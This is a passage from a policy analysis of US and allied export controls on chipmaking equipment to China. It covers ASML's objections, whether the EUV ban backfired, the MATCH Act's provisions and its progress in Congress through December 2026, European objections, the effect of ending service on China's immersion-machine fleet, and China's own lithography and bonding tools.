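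ASML repeated the warning on 14 October, when its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the American bill would speed up China's development of rival technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). In an interview reported on 2 December, Fouquet said that controls should protect the most advanced technology but should not shut a country out of the global supply chain altogether. He argued that selling China machines more than ten years behind the frontier preserves the technology gap.

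ASML has a lot of money at stake in this argument. China accounted for a third of its sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) reported quarterly sales of €9.3 billion and raised its forecast for the year to between €43 billion and €45 billion. In October it raised the lower end to €44 billion, 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports. On these forecasts, its 2026 sales to China would be about €9 billion.

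The October results also show how much China's purchases vary. *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (Rochefort, 2026) reported that ASML's sales there had more than doubled from one quarter to the next. A year earlier, China had accounted for 42 per cent of ASML's business in one quarter, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and Dassen had predicted a return to "more reasonable" levels. China's share fell partly because other customers were buying much more. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that ASML's total sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 55 per cent higher than a year before, and that its profit had risen from €2.1 billion to €5 billion.

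Given this boom, ASML's motive is not simply to protect this year's revenue. Its managers say they can't meet demand in 2027 and 2028, so the company could probably sell some of its capacity elsewhere. An analyst cited by Reuters thought the American bill would cost ASML a "single digit" percentage of its sales. China accounts for 20 per cent of sales, so the estimate implies ASML would keep or replace more than half of that business.

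The larger risk for ASML is a Chinese competitor. Fouquet says the company has held close to 100 per cent of China's lithography market for almost 30 years. A Chinese maker of immersion machines would threaten that position first and could later compete abroad. In July, rumours of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV machines sent equipment makers' shares down sharply. ASML's strong interest in preventing a Chinese rival makes its warning self-serving, but also gives it good reason to judge the danger carefully.

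In October Fouquet said Chinese lithography companies posed no competitive threat because they had made little progress and lacked drive, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). This seems to conflict with his phrase "a matter of survival". The two statements can both be true if Chinese factories have little reason to buy a poor domestic machine while ASML still sells them a good one, but would have every reason to once it stopped. ASML would also benefit if shareholders believed the October statement and legislators believed the other.

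A harder problem for Fouquet's argument is that he supports protecting the most advanced technology. By his reasoning, the ban that has kept EUV from China since 2019 should have driven it to build its own EUV machine. The likeliest justification is that EUV is harder to develop. It took ASML 17 years of research, while immersion lithography is older and better understood. A ban can hold a country back until it builds a substitute, which would probably take much less time for immersion machines.

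### The estimate of 10 to 15 years

Fouquet was more positive about the ban in December 2024, when he told the Dutch newspaper NRC that it was effective and would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind (TrendForce, 2024).

Chips on sale since then suggest a shorter lag. SMIC's N+3 process, which appeared in late 2025, is not quite as dense as the 5 nm process that TSMC used for Huawei's phones in October 2020, which puts SMIC a little more than five years behind TSMC. Huawei's phone processor trails the best Android chips by only about three years in performance.

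China's lag could grow even as its chipmaking advances. The N+4 process that Ahmad and Wagner outlined would roughly match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. If SMIC introduced it in 2028, it would arrive eight years after TSMC's.

Fouquet's range fits the machines much better than the chips. He told Reuters that the DUV tools ASML sells to China use technology from 2015, which makes it 11 years old. But that lag is a direct result of the export rules, which determine how old a machine must be before ASML may sell it, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers can do with the machine.

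### Did the ban build a rival?

Paul Triolo, a specialist in China's technology policy, argues that the American strategy has backfired. In *Innovation under Pressure*, Triolo (2026) writes that the attempt to control technological "choke points" has "been shown to have failed", because Chinese officials and companies responded effectively. Chinese factories had been reluctant to use inferior domestic tools while they could buy better ones abroad. The October 2022 controls removed that choice and gave Chinese toolmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. Triolo expects that by 2028 every new factory in China will be able to run with half its tools made domestically, even without government support.

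Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar case about processors in May 2026, telling CNBC that Nvidia had "largely" handed China's AI chip market to Huawei. Like Fouquet, Huang was speaking for a company that wanted to keep selling to China. Rhodium Group, a research firm that is not a supplier, had reached a related conclusion near the end of the Biden administration. Its *Slaying Self-Reliance* found that the controls had set off a rush to stockpile foreign equipment and had accelerated the efforts of Huawei and SMIC.

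Whether the ban backfired depends on what China would have done without it. China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than any of these measures. The state set up its main chip investment fund in 2014, five years before ASML's licence expired. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist, told Global Times that China would reach its goal "with or without external blockades". If he is right, the controls at most changed how soon China will reach it.

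Triolo rejects the idea that China "has always aggressively pursued self-reliance" in chips, and the behaviour of its companies supports him. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and Huawei had its best processors made in Taiwan until the United States stopped it. The companies wanted the best supplier, but the controls gave them the same interest in a domestic industry that the government already had.

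More recent evidence points the other way. According to Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*, after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processor to China, Lutnick told senators that Chinese cloud companies wanted the chips but Beijing had not let them buy any. He said Beijing wanted to keep investment focused on domestic industry. Beijing may have responded this way because of years of sanctions, so the episode can't show what it would have done in 2019. But it suggests that lifting the controls now would not return China to its old dependence.

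Without the Dutch decision, SMIC would probably have received its EUV machine in 2019, spent a year or two learning to use it, and ordered more. China would now have better chips but weaker toolmakers. Huawei might still have stacked circuits, as AMD does even though it has access to every tool it wants, but Huawei would have had denser layers and less need to hurry.

Triolo's evidence is also much stronger for the American controls of 2022 than for the EUV ban. The toolmakers he credits with rapid progress make equipment for etching, depositing, cleaning and measuring, for which Chinese substitutes already existed. SMIC still depends on ASML's machines for its advanced production, and Triolo writes that pushing them beyond their intended limits often gives low and inconsistent yields. He also thinks the day when Chinese firms are free of US technology is "still quite distant". If the choke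 point still forces SMIC to accept poor yields, it has not failed completely, even if it has also strengthened SMIC's domestic suppliers.

### Does the workaround prove that the ban works?

Defenders of the ban can draw the opposite conclusion from the same workaround. Huawei needs more silicon, more process steps and a difficult bonding method to make a chip that is still slower than its rivals', and it accepts this only because it can't have EUV. The American Enterprise Institute argues more generally in its June paper that the controls have "successfully denied" China the machines, that Huawei makes a fraction of what US-aligned companies produce, and that Chinese AI laboratories are short of computing power as a result.

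In this argument, Huawei's progress counts as evidence that the ban worked, but so would a lack of progress. The claim is meaningful only if some possible result would count against it. The table lists four such results and where each stood in late 2026.

| Result that would count against the ban | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company that can buy EUV-made chips prefers folded ones made without EUV | No known case; Xiaomi, which has the choice, uses a 3 nm chip |
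| Folded chips cost no more for the same performance | Huawei publishes no costs, but folding uses 25 to 30 per cent more silicon |
| Folded chips run as fast as the best flat ones | Apple's newest core is about 2.4 times as fast |
| Huawei supplies AI computing power on Nvidia's scale | Less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate |

This evidence suggests that the ban still limits Huawei. The last row is weaker support than it looks, because the controls on memory also limit Huawei's output. Huawei's sales inside China don't show whether the ban is working either, because its customers there often have no alternative.

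Cost is the item most likely to change without outsiders noticing. He Tingbo told the conference in May that Huawei's solution was "feasible and affordable" and that the new chip could "fully compete" with those made the usual way. SMIC's profits could be rising because production is affordable, or because customers with no other supplier are paying high prices.

He Tingbo has another answer to the claim that Huawei is merely paying more for less. She told reporters that she had come to see Huawei's difficulties as problems others would face ten years later. Transistors are getting harder to shrink even with EUV, so every chipmaker may eventually have to gain speed by stacking logic. In that case, part of Huawei's extra spending would be an early investment, and the ban would have given it practice that its competitors lacked.

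That is possible for phones, where Huawei may well be the first to sell a processor with some split logic. It is less likely for AI, where Nvidia will probably stack logic before Huawei does. Even then, a head start helps only if rivals cannot soon apply the same technique to better transistors.

In the same paper, the American Enterprise Institute warns that without urgent limits on older machines, Huawei will be able to make enough advanced chips to challenge American leadership in AI. This is compatible with its claim that the ban has succeeded, because the ban on EUV mainly limits how good each chip is, while older machines determine how many China can make. But the ban's success then becomes a reason for more controls, and its failure would be one too. This is another reason to decide in advance how to test whether the ban is working.

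### How long a delay is worth having

A third view, between those two, is that the ban buys only a limited amount of time. Gina Raimondo said in 2024, as commerce secretary, that the controls were working, but she took this third view later that year. PhoneArena's *U.S. Commerce Secretary calls chip sanctions against China "a fool's errand"* reports that she described export controls as only "speed bumps". FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, also accepts that the United States "cannot fully prevent" China from building its own chip factories.

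Delaying China's chipmaking becomes less valuable as knowledge spreads, and some knowledge is spreading. SMIC is licensing its best processes to Hua Hong, and one of Triolo's industry contacts called the switch from foreign to Chinese tools the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". But engineers do not learn to build an EUV light source by getting better at multi-patterning or bonding. Those skills help China get more from the machines it has, and the gains will shrink as the machines reach their limits. China can fall further behind even if it learns quickly, because TSMC and Nvidia keep improving.

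Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, was published on 2 December 2026. It estimates, under two scenarios, how the computing power installed in the United States might shift relative to all that is available to Chinese firms, including foreign processors. In one, President Trump makes deals that let Chinese companies rent American computing power. In the other, Washington enforces strict controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws permission to sell the H200.

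| US lead in computing power | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls on finished processors raise the American lead in 2030 from 5 times to 17 times if China's factories expand slowly, but only from 3 times to 5 times if they expand quickly. The controls therefore have much more effect when China cannot make its own processors, which depends partly on the machines its factories have. LogicFolding is unlikely to produce the faster growth by 2030, because it will only just have reached Huawei's AI processors.

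Which year matters most depends on how fast one expects AI to improve. Goujon and Reynolds describe a dispute over "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic, an American AI company, and many supporters of strict controls think it could soon give the leader a decisive advantage. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. They could therefore see a twelvefold lead in 2027 as justifying the controls even if it later shrank to fivefold. Huang and others expect AI to improve more gradually. They think a brief lead is worth little and that the United States would be at a lasting disadvantage if Chinese industry no longer needed American chips.

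Goujon and Reynolds think the US government will most likely muddle along between their two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep it from committing to either. They expect Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance in the meantime.

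## April to December 2026: the dispute over older machines and China's own replacements

Huawei can make folded chips without EUV machines, but it needs DUV machines to print every layer. A folded chip needs more printing than a flat one, because it has two sets of transistors and wiring and uses 25 to 30 per cent more silicon. The more Huawei relies on folding, the more time SMIC needs on its immersion DUV machines.

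China has several hundred of these machines and can still buy more. The Dutch government has required a licence for ASML's common NXT:1980i since September 2024, but it seems to have approved most of the sales. China has also kept buying other equipment. According to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest American and allied suppliers in 2024. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022, when the United States introduced its countrywide controls.

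In April 2026, seven weeks before Huawei announced LogicFolding, members of Congress proposed banning all sales of immersion machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* links their move to inaction at the Commerce Department, which had updated its chip controls every year from October 2022 but made no substantive change after December 2024.

### What the MATCH Act would ban

On 2 April, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would replace rules that depend on a machine's model and the factory that receives it. It would cover every immersion machine sold anywhere in China, however accurately the machine aligns patterns, except at existing plants that foreign companies own and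 run.

The bill is even stricter on five Chinese chip companies. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership* lists them as Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, with all their subsidiaries and affiliates. Suppliers could sell almost no equipment of any kind to these companies' factories. The same would apply to Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools.

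The bill would also end servicing, which it defines to include installation, calibration, repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting, so an ASML engineer could not even advise a Chinese factory over the phone.

ASML is Dutch, and the United States has no direct authority over what the Netherlands exports. The bill therefore gives allied governments a deadline:

1. Within 60 days, US officials list the machines and factories that need controls. Meanwhile, diplomats ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt the same restrictions.
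2. After 150 days, the officials either certify to Congress that every supplier country has done so or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a country is making verifiable progress.
3. If any country has not complied, the United States applies its own controls to machines from that country.

The last step relies on an expanded version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. A foreign machine would fall under US law if it were the direct product of American technology, contained any controlled American parts, or contained chips presumably made with American technology. Practically every modern machine contains such chips. The American share of a machine's value, which was too small for Washington to block SMIC's EUV order in 2018, would no longer matter.

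ASML would find such a rule hard to ignore. The American Enterprise Institute points out that Cymer, a Californian company, makes light sources for ASML's machines. The United States could restrict those parts even if a court or the Dutch government rejected its claim over the whole machine.

Under current rules, if a Chinese factory orders an NXT:1980i to make 28 nm chips for cars, ASML needs a Dutch licence, which it will probably get, but no American one. Under the bill, the Netherlands would have 150 days to start refusing such licences. If it didn't, ASML would also need an American licence, which the Commerce Department would refuse.

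### The softer House version

Baumgartner rewrote the bill within three weeks. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the new version was milder but kept the nationwide restriction on immersion machines. The table compares the original bill with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which he offered to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

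| | Original, 2 April | Committee text, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Applications to sell | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |
| Chip companies singled out | Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

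The committee text refers to an earlier law instead of naming the three companies. AllMind AI's *U.S. lawmakers scale back bill targeting Chinese chipmaking* names them. The text still covers any Chinese-owned factory in China that makes advanced chips, which reduces the effect of leaving out Huawei and Hua Hong. But officials would first have to establish that a particular Hua Hong factory makes such chips, which could take time, and SMIC is already licensing its best processes to Hua Hong.

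The committee text also says that nothing in it directs officials to impose controls that allied countries do not match. This protects American toolmakers from losing Chinese customers to Dutch and Japanese rivals.

A longer deadline gives Chinese buyers more time to stock up, a risk noted in both versions. Chinese factories could buy 37 more machines in 150 days, or 59 in 240 days, at their 2024 pace of about 90 a year. AEI blames the last buying rush on the gap between the informal agreement of January 2023 and the wider Dutch controls of September 2024.

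According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the main change is that the restrictions would become law instead of departmental rules, so only Congress could relax them. They would still lapse after five years, so if the act passed at the end of 2026, they would end in late 2031, the year Huawei hopes to reach 1.4 nm-class density.

### From committee to the defence bill

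The House committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April, with the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer among the sponsors. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), published by Ricketts's office, the sponsors said they wanted to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment they cannot build themselves.

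Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) proposed adding it, with the 240-day deadline, to the House's version. A month later, senior senators decided to include the act in a package of changes to the Senate's version, along with two bills on AI processors. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) called this a big win for "China hawks" but noted strong opposition from the technology industry. China's government condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

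By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators from the two chambers had to agree on a common text before the end of the year.

On 3 December the MATCH Act seemed close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export control bills to the defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The three bills are presumably those in the July package, which included the MATCH Act.

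Five days later, on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the act too broad and in need of changes. If lawmakers could not agree on those in time, he said, Congress might not consider it until the following year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors of a postponed bill would have to introduce it again. The act was not yet law and its place in the defence bill was uncertain, but Gallego still expected enough support for further restrictions on China's access to chip technology.

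The version under discussion in late 2026 appears closer to the original than to the House committee's version. According to recent reports, allies would again have 150 days, and @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer, writes that the Senate's text would end servicing as well as sales. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, the allies' deadline would fall in late May 2027.

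### Objections in Europe and from industry

The Dutch government mainly objects that the United States would be deciding what the Netherlands may export. It formally rejected the act in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) that he saw the link to the defence bill as the main danger and wanted Congress to undo that link.

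Members of the Dutch parliament also appealed directly to Congress, writing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, said the cabinet would send a letter of its own, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). Sjoerdsma planned to hold talks in Washington the following week.

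The European Commission supports the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on export controls through consultation and not impose them on each other. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, cites a senior European official who said that the White House, when questioned by the EU, described the act simply as an initiative of Congress. Sjoerdsma nonetheless discussed the act in Washington with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*.

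葉 reports that JPMorgan estimates the act would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. That is about half of China's present share of the company's sales. The Japanese toolmakers Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would also face the new restrictions.

American toolmakers have mixed interests. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had combined revenue of $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and could lose more of that business. But they already face tighter rules than ASML and would benefit if their foreign rivals had to follow the same rules. In 2024, ASML sold almost four times as much to Chinese companies on US restricted lists as the three American companies combined.

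CNAS admits that allied equipment makers would lose sales while American chipmakers and AI companies would gain from weaker Chinese competition. It argues that the allies should accept this because American leadership in AI serves them too. The Dutch parliament would be hard to persuade, especially if the United States keeps selling American AI processors to China.

### The case for restricting older machines

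AEI and CNAS both think the EUV ban works but leaves a way around it. China can make up for slower processors by using more of them, and CNAS notes that the extra electricity is less of an obstacle because China is building new energy sources ten times as fast as the United States. AEI estimates that China has only 1 to 2 per cent of the chip production capacity of the United States and its partners, and AEI wants to act before that share grows.

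Both think tanks want a ban on sales to all of China. A Chinese company that is not on a restricted list can order a machine to make ordinary chips, and officials in Washington or The Hague cannot easily check what the factory prints with it years later. A countrywide ban would make those checks unnecessary.

AEI also proposes to define the restricted machines by what they can do, using measures such as wavelength, aperture and overlay, instead of by the type of chip the buyer says it will make. AEI says this would still allow the sale of some immersion machines. But SMIC has made 7 nm chips with machines that align patterns only to within 2.5 nm. A threshold strict enough to stop this would probably cover nearly all the immersion machines ASML sells to China, so it would have almost the same effect as the MATCH Act.

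One way around a ban would be to buy a machine's parts separately and assemble them in China. AEI wants controls on vital components too because of this risk, but argues that assembling a machine from parts is much harder than buying a complete one.

Neither think tank wants the United States to begin with its own extraterritorial rule. AEI calls that a last resort. CNAS calls it an "extreme measure" but considers it useful in negotiations, because allies may agree to restrictions of their own to avoid it. The MATCH Act would turn this threat into a legal duty with a fixed date, which would make the threat more credible but leave American officials less room to compromise.

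Critics say tighter controls would push China to build its own machines. CNAS answers that China has been trying to make its chip industry self-sufficient for more than a decade and would continue without new restrictions, which can only slow the effort. This argument addresses China's intentions better than its ability to carry them out, because a ban would also take away the foreign machines that its factories prefer.

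### Why a sales ban would not be enough

China already has far more immersion machines than it needs for advanced chips. On AEI's figures, one machine could make at most 2.4 million passes a year, and a 7 nm-class wafer needs roughly 92 to 116. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so:

60,000 × 12 × about 104 passes ≈ 75 million passes a year

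75 million ÷ 2.4 million ≈ 31 machines

Machines stop for maintenance and adjustment. Even if they managed only half of their theoretical maximum, SMIC would need about 62, less than a fifth of the roughly 350 in China. Making the silicon for 1.5 million Ascend processors would take only about six machines.

Most of the fleet makes memory and older chips, and China would not move it all to 7 nm production without good reason. But the calculation suggests that a ban on new sales alone would take years to limit Huawei's output of AI processors. Until then, the dispute over servicing the machines already in China matters more than the one over sales.

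An industry expert cited by CNAS says ASML's machines need specialist maintenance about every six months. CNAS thinks the fleet would degrade significantly within a year without this service, while regular maintenance could keep a machine running for up to 30 years. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group connected to the think tank FDD, is more cautious, forecasting that the act could make Huawei's fleet obsolete "within a few years".

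The two forecasts may describe different stages. A machine that nobody calibrates would first lose accuracy, and multi-patterning needs the most accuracy. If a machine's overlay error grew from 2.5 nm to 5 nm, it might still be good enough for many older chips but no longer able to place the cuts on a 7 nm chip. Advanced production would then suffer first, as the act's supporters intend.

However, the size of the fleet gives China time. Its engineers could move the best machines to advanced factories and take spare parts from the rest. If half of the working machines failed every year, the number would fall from 350 to 175, then 88, then 44, dropping below 62 after three years. If a fifth failed every year, it would take eight years to drop below 62. Both calculations assume that the remaining machines stay accurate and that their parts are interchangeable, which is optimistic. They also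 assume that China would give up much of its production of memory and ordinary chips. Even so, a ban might take longer to have its full effect than CNAS expects.

### The case against ending service

@lithos_graphein thinks ending service would be a serious mistake. The engineer, who claims 30 years of experience in lithography, published the argument on 23 November 2026, while the act awaited a Senate decision. The article focuses on what would happen to the 350 machines once ASML had to abandon its service contracts.

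The engineer says Chinese toolmakers would take over the machines and could service them, dismantle them and copy them part by part. The article values the fleet at more than $25 billion, or about $71 million per machine, and names the toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna as the likely beneficiary.

In the engineer's view, the data that the machines produce would be worth even more than the parts. A running machine records large amounts of information about its own condition, which ASML uses to improve its designs but the factories that use the machine cannot see. A Chinese company with access to this information could learn how hundreds of machines behave in real production, which it could not learn in a laboratory, and could eventually build the machine models that the United States wants to keep out of China. Export controls on lithography would then be permanently useless.

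The article also denies that time is running out and describes time as "Washington's friend." Nikon builds immersion machines that the engineer considers as good as ASML's, but even Nikon cannot get them into advanced factories, because a chipmaker that has built its production around one supplier's specifications has little reason to switch. The engineer argues that a Chinese start-up will face the same obstacle as long as ASML sells some immersion machines to China, and that the chips China can make with those machines will meanwhile become obsolete.

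Ending service would give China less new access to the hardware than the engineer suggests. The machines are already in China, so a government determined to copy one could have taken it apart long ago. The fear of losing ASML's support discourages an individual factory from letting a competitor open its machines, but it would hardly stop Beijing from setting one aside for study. The larger gain would be access to working production lines, because factories would have to let Chinese engineers in to keep the machines running. Whether those engineers could also read the data depends on how well ASML has protected it.

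CNAS sees the same situation as a burden for China, whose few top lithography engineers would have to choose between keeping old machines running and designing new ones. But the two jobs overlap, because engineers who work out why a lens or a wafer stage is failing also learn how to build a better one. CNAS is probably right about the first year or two, when factories would need emergency repairs, and the engineer about the longer term.

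The act also complicates the engineer's argument because it would cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts. The House committee's text lists light sources, optics and lasers among the components officials should consider restricting. A company that learned how an ASML machine works would still have to make or smuggle the most difficult parts.

The case for the ban depends partly on how soon AI will become decisive, which is disputed. If it happens within a few years, slowing China's factories in 2028 could be worth the help the ban would give Chinese toolmakers in the 2030s. If it takes longer, the United States would be giving up a lasting advantage for a short one. The surplus of machines weakens the case either way, because it delays the ban's benefit and gives Chinese engineers more years to learn.

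Congress could also stop new sales while allowing limited service. ASML's engineers would then keep control of the machines, and the fleet would stop growing. The House committee's text would allow this, because it requires a licence for servicing but doesn't order officials to refuse one. The engineer would still object to ending sales, because that gives Chinese toolmakers a market without their strongest competitor. But a factory with a well-maintained ASML machine would have less reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese one.

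### China's own machines

Chinese companies are trying to build both kinds of machine, and in both cases a prototype is a long way from a tool that factories can use.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. CNAS gives 2030 as the earliest date for a commercially viable machine and warns that Beijing has a record of overstating such breakthroughs. A Chinese team may need less than ASML's 17 years because it knows the method works and can study published research, but it still has to make the machine fast and reliable enough for a factory.

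Even if a machine were ready in 2030, SMIC would have little time to learn to use it, design a process around it and raise the yield in time to help Huawei meet its 2031 density target. Huawei would more likely have to reach that target by adding layers of silicon made on immersion machines.

The prototype might also explain why Lutnick told ASML in June 2026 that an EUV machine might be operating in China. American officials could have picked up signs of a Chinese-built machine and mistaken it for one of ASML's, or suspected it contained ASML parts. This is only a guess, but it fits both the accusation and ASML's denial.

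In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said that EUV remains essential and that Chinese teams are developing it. His statement fits Ahmad and Wagner's finding that two layers of SMIC's current silicon cannot reach the 2031 target. It also suggests that Huawei sees LogicFolding as a way to improve its chips both before and after it has EUV. A company with both technologies could stack two layers of much smaller transistors, as AMD plans to do with silicon from TSMC.

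China's immersion machines are closer to production. CNAS reports that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Chinese start-up. AEI describes what is probably the same machine, designed for 28 nm chips, and says SMIC was trying it out for 7 nm and possibly 5 nm production. This is consistent with the 28 nm label, which describes what the machine can do without elaborate multi-patterning. ASML's NXT:1980i can likewise print the layers of both older and advanced chips.

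A Chinese machine would have to be fast and accurate to replace ASML's. AEI puts the speed of the NXT:1980i class at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. If a domestic machine ran at half that speed, a factory would need twice as many. If its alignment were worse, yields would fall on the chips for which China most needs a substitute. CNAS says new lithography tools take years to become commercially viable and are hard for chipmakers to introduce into existing production.

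According to some forecasts, China will be able to build immersion machines by 2030 that are as good as the ones it cannot legally buy. The engineer rejects these forecasts because Chinese toolmakers have been failing at lithography for nearly two decades. Those failures happened while Chinese factories could buy whatever immersion machines they liked. They are a less reliable guide to what would happen under the MATCH Act, which would give the factories a strong reason to help a domestic supplier.

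### Bonding machines as another point of control

Besides lithography machines, Huawei needs machines that align two wafers and bond them together for LogicFolding. The Taiwanese professor B.W. Yang says Chinese companies can buy these more easily than machines that attach individual chips. A ban on bonding machines would target folding more directly than a ban on immersion machines, which China uses for almost every kind of chip.

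Neither version of the MATCH Act names bonding machines, but the original lists related tools, which etch and fill through-silicon vias. Huawei would need these copper-filled holes even more if it added a third layer. The House committee's text no longer names the tools, though some may fall under the broader equipment categories it cites.

Officials could add bonding machines later, because both versions require a yearly review to identify equipment that China does not produce in large numbers and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. If Yang is right that the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech can already supply equipment for today's pitch, ordinary bonding machines might not qualify, but the more accurate ones that Huawei needs for a pitch of 720 nm still might. If bonding machines were added, Austria, home to the specialist EV Group, would count as a supplier country and face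 the same deadline as the Netherlands.

The act could also restrict bonding machines without listing them, because its ban on sales to advanced Chinese factories covers nearly all equipment. If SMIC bonds the wafers in the factory that makes its 7 nm-class chips, a foreign supplier could not sell it a bonding machine. If Huawei bonds them at a separate plant, the original version of the act would still ban the sale, because it covers any factory that Huawei owns or directs. Under the House committee's version, officials would have to show that a plant that only joins finished wafers is producing advanced chips.

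Both versions would also make it harder for Naura and Piotech to buy foreign parts. The original lists the two companies among ten Chinese toolmakers it describes as especially important to the link between China's civilian and military industries. Restricting these parts could slow Huawei more than a ban on Austrian machines, since domestic suppliers would be Huawei's obvious alternative.

Controls on bonding equipment would also affect factories that make ordinary consumer products, since Sony uses a similar method for image sensors. Until about 2030, when Huawei plans to start folding AI processors, a ban would mainly limit phone chips. It would be most useful if it stopped Chinese factories from buying the next, more accurate generation of bonding machines before Huawei needs them, which would require the United States and Austria to act well before 2030.
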